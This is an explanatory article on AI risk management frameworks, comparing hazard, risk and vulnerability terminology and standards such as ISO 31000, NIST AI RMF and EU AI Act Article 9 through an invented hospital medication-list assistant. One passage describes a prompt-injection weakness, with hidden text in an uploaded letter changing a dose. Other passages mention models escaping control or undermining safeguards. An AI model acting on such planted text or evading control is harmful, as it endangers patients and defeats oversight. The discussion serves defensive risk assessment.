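# Risk management frameworks for AI systems: hazard taxonomies, vulnerability studies and hazard analysis

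## Hazards, vulnerabilities and risks: the terms and the studies named after them

A risk management framework for an AI system is a continuing process in which an organisation looks for ways the system could cause harm, estimates how severe and likely each harm is, reduces the risks it can, and repeats the work as the system and its uses change. The nuclear, aerospace and medical-device industries had such processes long before anyone applied them to AI. People who assess AI systems have borrowed their vocabulary from safety engineering, computer security and disaster research, where many of the same words have different meanings. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observed that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and warned that loose use of safety terms can give a false sense of safety.

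Most of the definitions come from three standards documents. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for the committees that write product standards. ISO 31073 defines terms for managing the risks that organisations face, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical national edition. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards in military systems. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current, amended version.

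Suppose a hospital sends 200 patients home each day, each with a list of medicines to take. An AI assistant drafts the list from the hospital record and the family doctor's letters, and a pharmacist checks each draft before it goes to the patient. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. The hospital and all figures about it are invented.

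### Harm, hazard and hazard source

Harm is the damage that risk management aims to prevent. Guide 51 limits it to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. The Department of Defense standard lists similar outcomes in its definition of "mishap", an event that results in unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. By that definition, a death that an attacker intends is not a mishap. ISO 31073 uses "harm" to define a hazard but doesn't define "harm" itself.

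These lists of harms are too short for AI. If the assistant copies one patient's HIV treatment onto another patient's list, and the second patient notices the error and ignores it, nobody is injured, but the first patient has lost medical privacy. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, adds violations of human rights, breaches of labour and intellectual property law, disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to communities. It also counts psychological harm as harm to health. In this wider sense, harm is damage to people, property, rights, society or the environment. Some hazard analysis methods use the term "loss" instead.

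The standards differ more seriously on "hazard". Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and ISO 31073 uses almost the same phrase. The UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, shares this definition and notes that it is broad enough to cover products, substances, processes, premises, infrastructure and activities. The hospital assistant is correctly called a hazard under this definition, but that is of little use because the only remedy it suggests is switching the assistant off. MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and Khlaaf also describes hazards as conditions. Under this second definition, a hazard might be "a finished list leaves out a medicine that the patient still needs", which a team can try to prevent, detect or correct.

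From here on, "hazard" has this second sense, a condition or state of a system that can lead to harm. The hazard source is the part, use, actor or circumstance it arises from. In the hospital, one source might be a records connection that sometimes fails without warning. When it fails, the draft omits a blood thinner, and that omission is the hazard. The patient takes the list home, which Guide 51 would call a hazardous situation because the patient is now exposed. The patient stops taking the drug, which is a hazardous event, and has a stroke, which is the harm. Teams will sometimes disagree about where one step ends and the next begins. They can settle this by convention, as long as they apply it consistently.

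### Two definitions of risk

Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The military standard uses the same pairing, and amendments of June 2023 added it to the European Union's AI Act, as Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati point out in *AI-Related Risk* (2024). In an example from Khlaaf, the hazard is that a language model's output encodes bias that harms some groups and favours others. To get the risk, Khlaaf rates the hazard's severity as "critical", because the output could contribute to injuries to several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten.

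In Guide 51, the probability in this definition depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose the assistant omits a needed medicine from one draft in a hundred, and the pharmacist misses one such omission in twenty. The 200 daily drafts then contain two omissions on average, and a faulty list reaches a patient about once every ten days. How often anyone comes to harm depends partly on whether the patient notices the gap or the family doctor corrects it in time.

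ISO 31073 defines risk quite differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing an organisation's risks, uses the same definition. Under it, the hospital's risks would include the chance that the assistant saves pharmacists less or more time than managers planned.

The difference matters when the hospital decides how to treat a risk. ISO 31073's treatments include sharing a risk through insurance and increasing it to pursue an opportunity. Insurance against negligence claims changes the effect of uncertainty on the hospital's budget, but the patient who went home without the blood thinner is in as much danger as before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) therefore follows ISO 31000's sequence of steps but gives Guide 51 priority for the content. Its definition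 of mitigation excludes risk transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm.

Objectives can include health and safety goals, so a hospital that aims to harm no patient through a medication list will find many of the same risks under either definition. The broader definition also allows for the harm of not using the assistant, which would be real if lists written by hand contained more mistakes. But under that definition, what counts as a risk depends on which objectives the managers write down, and the patients, who bear the harm, may have no part in writing them. For safety work, the better starting point is the Guide 51 definition of risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood.

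Some of the confusion between risk and hazard is older than AI. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, notes that the French word *risque* also means the potential source of harm, which is called a hazard in English.

The standards also have three names for a measure that removes a hazard or lowers its risk: "risk reduction measure", "mitigation measure" and "risk control". "Safeguard" can cover all three, and it avoids confusion with hazard analysis methods in which "control" has another meaning. The pharmacist's check is a safeguard. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. ISO 31073 cautions that safeguards do not always have the effect people assume, and that residual risk can include unidentified risks. Teams keep a running record, called a hazard log, of the hazards, causes, ratings and safeguards, along with the evidence that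 the safeguards work.

### Threats and the two senses of "vulnerability"

In security work, a threat is an actor or event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means exposing data to the wrong people, tampering with the data or the system's behaviour, or stopping the system from working. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system that a threat can use. Suppose the hospital assistant also reads letters that patients upload, and hidden text in a letter can make it change a dose. The vulnerability is that the assistant acts on such text, the threat is whoever plants it, and the wrong dose on the finished list is a hazard. Khlaaf describes this kind of overlap, writing that a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from its surroundings, which limits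 the harms that a search for vulnerabilities can find.

Disaster researchers use the word differently. They divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and Zanotti and colleagues apply this division to AI. In their running example of a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, with its intensity, duration and frequency. Exposure is the number of people, buildings and other assets that the eruption would affect. Vulnerability is how easily those people and assets are harmed, which depends on things like evacuation plans, shelters and emergency supplies. Risk exists only where all three are present, and a minor hazard can carry a high risk if exposure is large. Zanotti and colleagues use this division to analyze risk, which they still define in terms of probability and severity.

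The division is useful because each component has its own remedies. Nobody can stop an eruption, but governments can refuse building permits near the crater. Governments can sometimes remove a technological hazard, as several did by banning asbestos. In the hospital, engineers could reduce the hazard by repairing the records connection, and managers could reduce exposure by not using the assistant for patients on many medicines. A nurse could reduce vulnerability by telephoning each patient two days after discharge, which would make errors less likely to harm patients without changing the error rate. The division also shows differences between patients that an average over 200 of them conceals. For example, a patient with failing kidneys who lives alone is in more danger from a wrong dose than one whose daughter is a nurse.

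The two senses of "vulnerability" are easy to confuse. Zanotti and colleagues say antivirus software and spam filters make people less vulnerable, as shelters do near a volcano. A security engineer would more naturally say that these tools protect a machine with weaknesses. The ISO 31073 definition covers both senses because it refers to the intrinsic properties of "something" that leave it susceptible to a source of risk. Guide 51 doesn't define the word itself, only "vulnerable consumer", meaning someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. From here on, "vulnerability" has only the security sense, and "susceptibility" means how easily exposed people come to harm.

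### What the OECD means by an "AI hazard"

Perset and Aranda distinguish between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses count as AI hazards, and so do AI-related risks, to the extent that they could lead to incidents.

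If the pharmacist catches a draft list with ten times the right dose of insulin, that episode is an AI hazard in the OECD's sense. To a safety engineer, it is evidence of a hazard that already existed, which is that the system can produce a list with a dangerous dose. The two usages overlap, because the OECD definition includes circumstances as well as events, and Perset and Aranda add that hazards can lie in a system's design, training and operating context. In practice, though, the OECD's term often refers to an event that has already happened and that somebody could report.

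Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm, so the insulin draft would be an incident for them and a hazard for the OECD. An OECD (2026) analysis of media reports keeps the OECD's two terms. Anyone comparing counts from two databases therefore needs to check how each defines them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on international news outlets through a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, so it will almost never include a near miss that a pharmacist corrects in the dispensary. The monitor can show a hospital what has gone wrong elsewhere, but its count of "hazards" is not an estimate of how many hazards a system has.

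### The taxonomy and the four activities

A risk management framework contains several kinds of study with similar names. Khlaaf distinguishes the framework, a continuous process across an organisation, from risk assessments, which are methods for identifying, evaluating and reporting a system's risks. In safety engineering, people usually identify hazards and hazardous events first, then assess, control and monitor their risk, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Everything in the table below is an activity that people carry out on a particular system, except the hazard taxonomy. A taxonomy is a tool, an ordered set of categories that prompts a search for hazards and helps to record the results.

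| | Question | Input | Output | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard taxonomy | What kinds of hazard should a search cover? | Past incidents, published lists, expert knowledge | Ordered categories with definitions | Known cases all fit; a case that fits nowhere reopens it |
| Hazard identification | Which hazards does this system have? | Description of the system and its use, a taxonomy, records from similar systems | A list of hazards, each with a short description | The team has covered every function, use and category, and further search adds nothing new |
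| Vulnerability study | Which weaknesses could an attacker use? | System design, access for testing, assumptions about attackers | A list of weaknesses, each with a rating | The team has examined every entry point within the agreed scope |
| Hazard analysis | How could a hazard arise, what could it lead to, and what would prevent it? | Identified hazards, system design, working procedures | Causes, consequences and proposed safeguards | Every cause found has a proposed safeguard or a recorded reason for having none |
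| Risk analysis | How severe and how likely is the harm? | Hazards and their causes, error rates, exposure figures | A severity and a likelihood for each harm | Every harm has a rating, with the evidence behind it |

Real documents do not follow these rows. Guide 51 includes the identification of hazards in "risk analysis", whereas ISO 31073 treats "risk identification" as a separate step and reserves "risk analysis" for understanding a risk and determining its level. The Department of Defense standard has a "preliminary hazard list", for which a contractor reviews accident reports and earlier analyses of similar systems, then records each hazard with its causes, combining identification with the beginning of an analysis. For the standard's "preliminary hazard analysis", the contractor identifies hazards, rates the initial risk of each and proposes safeguards, so one document covers three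 rows. An organisation that commissions a study would do better to specify the output it wants than to rely on the title.

For the hospital assistant, the results might look like this:

- The taxonomy has a category for information missing from an output, which prompts the team to look for missing medicines, doses and allergy warnings.
- Hazard identification records that a finished list can leave out a blood thinner the patient still needs.
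- The vulnerability study reports that hidden text in an uploaded letter can change a dose on the draft.
- Hazard analysis traces the missing blood thinner to a failed records connection, finds that the pharmacist checks the draft against the same incomplete record, and proposes that the assistant produce no draft until the full record has loaded.
- Risk analysis estimates that a list without a needed medicine reaches a patient about once every ten days, and that the worst plausible result is death.

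## How AI risk management frameworks are built

Most AI risk management frameworks follow a cycle of steps that ISO 31000 sets out for all organisations. They differ in who has to follow them and in how much guidance they give on finding hazards. Some list risks to look for, while others leave organisations to identify the risks themselves.

### The ISO 31000 cycle

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) is a 16-page standard that covers any type of risk. It consists of guidelines, so organizations can follow it but can't be certified to it. ISO last confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it as due for revision.

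The cycle begins with scope, context and criteria. The organisation decides what it will assess, describes the setting, and decides how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these choices determine which kinds of impact get attention and which stakeholders have a say. The hospital's managers might include the assistant, the records connection and the pharmacist's check in the scope, and might set a criterion that a list that omits a needed medicine should reach a patient at most once a year.

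The next step is risk identification, which ISO 31073 defines as "finding, recognising and describing risks". A team can work from existing lists of risks or question experts and the people affected. It enters the results in a risk register, the equivalent of a hazard log in general risk management. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the register also document the scope, assumptions and search methods, which lets a later reviewer see where the team looked as well as what it found. The hospital's register would now include the risk that the finished list leaves out a blood thinner.

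Risk analysis establishes how the omission could happen, what it could lead to and how likely it is. With the error rates assumed earlier, a faulty list reaches a patient about once every ten days. The team then evaluates the risk by comparing this rate with the criterion, and finds that it is more than thirty times the limit. eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes evaluation as the step that determines the scale, significance and priority of each risk.

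In the treatment step, the hospital chooses and implements a safeguard, such as blocking drafts until the full record has loaded. Monitoring and review then show whether the block works and whether anything else has changed. Consultation and record-keeping continue throughout the cycle.

Teams often have to return to earlier steps. According to ISO 31000, new experience, knowledge and analysis can lead to revisions at every stage. Ziosi and colleagues add that organisations can't easily treat their objectives as fixed from the start, because those objectives depend partly on what teams learn from identification and analysis. If the hospital's team discovers halfway through that patients can upload letters to the assistant, it has to widen the scope and search again.

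IEC 31010, a companion standard to ISO 31000, describes many techniques for identifying risks, investigating their causes and estimating their likelihood and consequences. ISO 31000 itself contains no technique for finding hazards. Users choose from the techniques in IEC 31010, which include HAZOP, for finding deviations from a system's intended operation, and FMEA, for examining how components can fail.

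### The framework and the assessment inside it

In ISO 31000, "risk assessment" covers only three of the risk management steps: identification, analysis and evaluation. Some writers use the term more narrowly. For example, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) includes only identification and analysis.

ISO 31000 uses "framework" for the leadership, roles, resources and arrangements for improvement that support the cycle, and calls the cycle the "process". Most AI frameworks combine the two, and from here on "framework" covers both.

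Suppose a consultant assesses the hospital assistant in March and reports that a failed records connection can remove a blood thinner from a patient's medication list. The assessment ends with that report. In June, the supplier replaces the underlying model. The hospital's framework determines whether anyone acts on the March report, who can pay for the repair, who has the authority to switch the assistant off, and whether the new model triggers a new assessment. Without these arrangements, even an excellent assessment may prevent no harm. A hospital can also have a policy, a committee and a named owner for every AI system, and still miss the blood thinner problem because nobody searched carefully for hazards.

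The people who assess a system also have to report what they find to the people who run the organisation. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that organisations use the risk registers of their technology systems as inputs to a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. Hospital managers would then see the assistant's risks alongside fire, fraud and staff shortages. But detail can be lost in the process, and managers who see only "AI errors: medium" cannot know that the worst case is a stroke.

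### ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk management cycle to AI. It is non-binding guidance for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). The US standards body ANSI says in its summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, that organisations should use the standard together with ISO 31000.

The main addition is in risk identification. ISO 31000 covers identification in a single clause, but 23894 divides it into five parts, which appear in the contents of the edition from Standards Australia (2023). Applied to the hospital, they might produce these entries:

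- Assets and their value: the patient's health, and the privacy of the hospital record.
- Risk sources: a records connection that sometimes fails without warning.
- Potential events and outcomes: the assistant drafts a list from an incomplete record.
- Controls, meaning safeguards: the pharmacist's check.
- Consequences: the patient stops taking a blood thinner and has a stroke.

The annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 describe common AI-related objectives and risk sources, and relate risk management to the stages of an AI system's life, according to iTeh Standards' page on the European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). Ziosi and colleagues mention some of these sources, including a complex environment, hardware problems, lack of transparency and technology that isn't ready for its intended use. They report that the AI standards recommend looking for events in incident reports on similar systems,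 usability studies and interviews with experts. They also describe a requirement to consider how well safeguards work in practice, including whether they could fail. A hospital that relies on a pharmacist's check, for example, would examine that check instead of assuming that it catches everything.

This guidance is much more helpful than ISO 31000, but its five parts are only headings, with no procedure for finding what belongs under them. A team could follow the guidance by filling them in after an afternoon's discussion, or after tracing every route by which a medicine gets onto the list.

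ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's whole AI management system, including its policies, roles, objectives and continuous improvement. It contains requirements, so an auditor can certify an organisation against it. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and can't be used for certification, although Irigoyen and colleagues describe both standards as certifiable. To be certified against 42001, an organisation must establish a process for assessing AI risks and another for assessing how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation chooses the techniques, so the certificate is much weaker evidence that the process has found the important hazards than that the process exists.

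Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation also determines its role, for example as a producer that develops AI, a provider that supplies it or a customer that uses it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that general-purpose models blur these roles, because some companies both develop and supply AI, and customers adapt models for new uses. If a hospital retrains a model on its own discharge records, it is no longer just a customer, and it has created hazards that the model's developer doesn't know about.

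Both standards use ISO 31000's definition of risk. Leone de Castris's *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* calls this an "organisational" approach, in contrast to the "product safety" approach of Guide 51 and the EU AI Act. A hospital that uses the ISO/IEC standards for safety work should therefore include preventing harm to patients in its objectives before it starts looking for risks.

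### NIST's framework and its profile for generative AI

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) in January 2023 for voluntary use in any sector. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST says that Govern applies to all stages of an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. Govern resembles the supporting arrangements in ISO 31000, and the other three functions resemble its cycle.

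Most hazard identification happens in Map. The organisation documents the system's purpose, users, setting and applicable laws. It also documents the risks of each component, including third-party software and data, and the possible effects on individuals, groups, communities and society. The framework suggests estimating the likelihood and size of each effect using evidence from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the development team. In Measure, the organisation applies tests and metrics and regularly tracks unanticipated risks. In Manage, it prioritises the risks and responds to them.

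A hospital that did this thoroughly would probably find the problem with the records connection, because it would have to consider the connection as a component. But the framework describes results an organisation should achieve, such as documented risks, without specifying how to achieve them. It has no equivalent of HAZOP, in which a team takes each part of a process in turn and asks what would happen if there were too much, too little or none of something.

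The Generative AI Profile, which NIST added in 2024, is more concrete. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and more than 200 actions to address them. Ziosi and colleagues note that it treats human behaviour and people's interaction with AI as important sources of risk, including misuse and unsafe repurposing. One of the 12 risks is confabulation, when a model confidently produces false content. A hospital considering this risk would look for invented medicines. The missing blood thinner fits better under the profile's category for third-party components, which a team might overlook if it thought of the assistant only as a language model.

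NIST (2026) released a draft successor to AI RMF 1.0, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December 2026. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI in general. The draft keeps the four functions of AI RMF 1.0, which remains the finished version while NIST collects comments.

Governments can give a voluntary framework more force. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a 2024 White House memorandum that required federal agencies to assess AI systems that affected people's rights or safety, in line with NIST's framework. The Trump administration replaced it in 2025. Regulators can also write frameworks for a single industry. OCC (2026), from the US regulator of national banks, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. It includes a method for sorting uses into risk tiers and a table that matches each part of the framework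 with an example of an AI risk.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is a European Union law that also applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems in the EU. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for those it calls high-risk, requires transparency for others and barely regulates the rest. The high-risk uses that Irigoyen and colleagues mention include hiring, credit, biometric identification and critical infrastructure. AI in certain products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, can also be high-risk.

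Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a documented risk management system throughout the system's life. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. If the hospital built its assistant and put it into service, the hospital would be the provider.

The article sets four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
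2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate further risks that come to light in data from the system's use after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified.

The provider must also test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and consider whether it could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

These duties are closer to safety engineering than the ISO/IEC standards are, because they start from harm to people. In the hospital's case, they would cover a missing blood thinner, a breach of medical privacy, and the foreseeable misuse of a pharmacist approving drafts without reading them. But Article 9 doesn't specify a technique or provide a detailed list of hazards. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a legal standard, and a provider could decide what meets it in a short meeting or through a systematic study.

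Article 9 also limits the provider's search to risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information for users. Suppose the hospital has too few pharmacists on Friday afternoons, when many patients go home. The provider can warn that the check takes time, or build in a delay, but it can't hire pharmacists. The hospital needs its own risk assessment to cover staffing.

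The requirements in Article 9 also depend on how the system is classified. Ziosi and colleagues warn that badly specified categories can lead organisations to treat a system as low-risk when it isn't, and that companies may exploit definitions to avoid duties. They consider general-purpose AI especially hard to classify because it doesn't fit one category. For example, a supplier might market the hospital assistant as an administrative tool for formatting letters, although staff use it to decide which medicines appear on the list.

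An amendment to the Act delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The delay gives CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee of Europe's standards bodies, more time to finish drafting a risk management standard for the Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Europe has already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, but Leone de Castris expects the new standards to use the Act's own definition of risk instead.

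### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that could cause serious harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with these binding duties.

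The Code's Safety and Security chapter contains the most detailed instructions for identifying risks of any framework here. A company that signs the Code first lists the risks that its model could create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Regardless of what it finds, it must also assess four named risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finally, it develops scenarios showing how each systemic risk could lead to harm.

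The Code's description of risk sources is unusually broad. Ziosi and colleagues list its categories as a model's capabilities, its propensities, its affordances and other sources such as configuration and context. A capability is something the model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing facts. Affordances include the model's tools and access. For example, a model that can write a prescription becomes more dangerous when it can also send it to a pharmacy.

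This procedure combines an open search with a fixed list, so a company can't satisfy the Code by checking only the four named risks. The company still decides how to run the search and how detailed to make the scenarios. The procedure also wouldn't identify the missing blood thinner, which is a serious hazard in one hospital but not a systemic risk of the model. The assistant's provider and the hospital still have to identify hazards themselves, even after the developer has followed the Code.

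### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have written their own frameworks. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The company selects a dangerous capability, describes the level at which it would cause concern, and tests its models for signs of that level. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before continuing development.

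Compared with the ISO 31000 cycle, much of the risk identification happens before anybody tests a model, when the company decides which capabilities to track. The tests then provide evidence about risks already on the list. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a tracked capability should create a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, because a threshold is useless without a test, but a company may then leave a serious hazard off the main list if nobody yet knows how to measure it. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this with a second group of risks for further research.

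Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or automating AI research, and on a few propensities, such as undermining safeguards. Their coverage of affordances and of the setting in which people use a model is less systematic. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, but only one has a pharmacist check each draft. The model would score the same on every capability test at both hospitals, but patients would be in far more danger at the one without the pharmacist's check.

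Ziosi and colleagues cite Meta and OpenAI as examples of companies that connect their thresholds to scenarios of harm. They say these scenarios tend to show that harm is possible but often neglect outside factors that affect its likelihood, such as who might attack and how. Thresholds have an advantage for a developer that can't foresee all the uses of its model, because it can test a capability before release, when there is no evidence yet about particular uses. Thresholds are less suited to risks that don't show up in a model's performance, including many risks to fundamental rights.

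A company framework binds only the company that wrote it, which can usually revise it. The text of a framework doesn't show whether the company follows it.

### US state laws on publishing a framework

Two US states have given these company frameworks legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers starting in January 2027.

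The California law requires a developer to describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and decides when to update the framework. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards, which could include those of NIST and ISO. The law doesn't dictate what the approach should be, so a developer with a weak method for finding hazards could comply by describing that method accurately and following it, although outsiders could then read the description and criticise the method.

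However, the law determines which risks the framework has to cover. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Medication errors that harm one patient at a time in hundreds of hospitals wouldn't qualify, even if they injured more than 50 people in total.

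### What the frameworks specify about finding hazards

None of these frameworks requires a particular hazard analysis technique, and there are reasonable arguments for leaving the choice open. A framework for every sector has to suit both a hospital and a bank. Ziosi and colleagues also note that general-purpose AI strains older techniques, which engineers developed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. A compulsory technique might soon be out of date. But without one, two organisations can both comply after hazard searches of very different quality, and an auditor who checks only that a risk register exists can't tell them apart. An organisation that wants a more reliable search can take its duties from one framework, its list of risks from another and its technique from IEC 31010.

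| Framework | Who has to follow it | Method for finding hazards | List of risks or risk sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Nobody; guidelines | Left to the user; IEC 31010 describes techniques | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nobody; guidance | Five headings, with the technique left to the user | Common AI risk sources, in an annex |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want the certificate | A risk assessment process of the organisation's own choosing | Examples only |
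| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Nobody; voluntary | Results to achieve, with the technique left to the user | General types of impact |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Nobody; voluntary | Suggested actions | 12 risks |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Four steps, with the technique left to the provider | Three broad areas: health, safety and fundamental rights |
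| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign it | A structured search followed by risk scenarios | Four named risks, five broad areas and types of risk source |
| Company capability thresholds | The company that wrote the framework | Varies; mostly tests for capabilities chosen in advance | The company's own list |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Left to the developer, which must publish its approach | Kinds of catastrophic risk, in the legal definition |

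## Setting the system boundary and the losses to prevent

Under any of these frameworks, a team has to write down which system it is assessing, how people will use it and what damage it wants to prevent before it can look for hazards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory. An engineer who examined only the robot couldn't tell which hazards to expect. In the care home it would touch frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force and very reliable control software. In the factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

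The same is true of software. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a US Department of Transportation white paper (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), sorts AI components by their role in a vehicle. The journey may go badly if the component that predicts traffic for the navigation system fails, but people may die if the one that detects obstacles does. The paper advises teams to study how a system interacts with its operators, other components and surroundings before looking for hazards, because some hazards arise from those interactions. The missing blood thinner is such a hazard, since the model can copy every medicine it receives and still produce a dangerous list.

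### What to write down first

A description of the system starts with its intended use. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A brochure that shows a nurse handing over a list without a pharmacist's check is therefore relevant to the intended purpose, even if the manual requires the check. The hospital's statement of intended use might be: "The assistant drafts medication lists for adults going home, from the hospital record and the family doctor's letters, and a pharmacist checks every draft before the patient receives it."

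The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It doesn't require bad intentions. For example, a ward doctor might use the assistant to choose doses for an inpatient, or the appointments software might copy an unchecked draft into a letter. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list such scenarios.

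Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reports that some providers of general-purpose AI forbid high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. This may reduce a provider's legal duties, but people can still use the system in those ways. In February 2026 the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on medical tools built on language models. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which isn't official policy, reports that delegates considered disclaimers insufficient and wanted technical barriers to misuse. The hospital could, for example, block the printing of any draft that a pharmacist hasn't approved.

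The description should also cover people who never use the system. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among those affected by self-driving cars. For the hospital, this group would include relatives who give patients their medicines and family doctors who rely on the medication list when they write the next prescription.

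Finally, the team records what the model is connected to. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes a format for describing AI agents at banks. Each description covers one deployed system, including the model version, the surrounding software, the tools and access rights, the hosting, the responsible owner and the date. An agent that can only read data in a test environment poses different risks from the same product with access to live accounts. Delegates at the MHRA workshop likewise said that deeper integration with patient records significantly increased the potential severity of errors by TORTUS, a product that transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes. A mistake in the record, rather than in a separate draft, can affect every later decision about the patient.

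### The list of losses

Khlaaf ties hazards to the harms or losses that stakeholders identify, so the team needs a list of losses before it can decide what counts as a hazard. If nobody lists the loss of medical privacy, for example, the team may see no hazard in a draft that contains another patient's HIV treatment. The hospital might list five losses:

1. A patient dies or is injured.
2. Someone learns private medical information that they have no right to know.
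3. Some groups of patients get worse care than others.
4. Patients stay in hospital longer than they need to.
5. Staff take the blame for errors they had no means of seeing.

Each entry describes damage and leaves out the cause. "The model invents a medicine" doesn't belong on the list, because it would lead analysts to focus on the model before they had looked at the rest of the system. Managers working alone would probably think of the first two losses and might miss the fifth, which a pharmacist would be more likely to raise. Ziosi and colleagues note that many frameworks recommend involving affected people at this stage, but that systematic methods for doing so remain limited or underused.

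### The operational design domain

Developers of self-driving cars state the conditions in which a car should work in a document called the operational design domain. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for the US road safety regulator, divides these conditions into six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. A domain might specify highways in daylight and dry weather, up to a certain speed. The car should be able to recognise when it is outside its domain. The boundaries can be hard to define because conditions such as rain vary in intensity.

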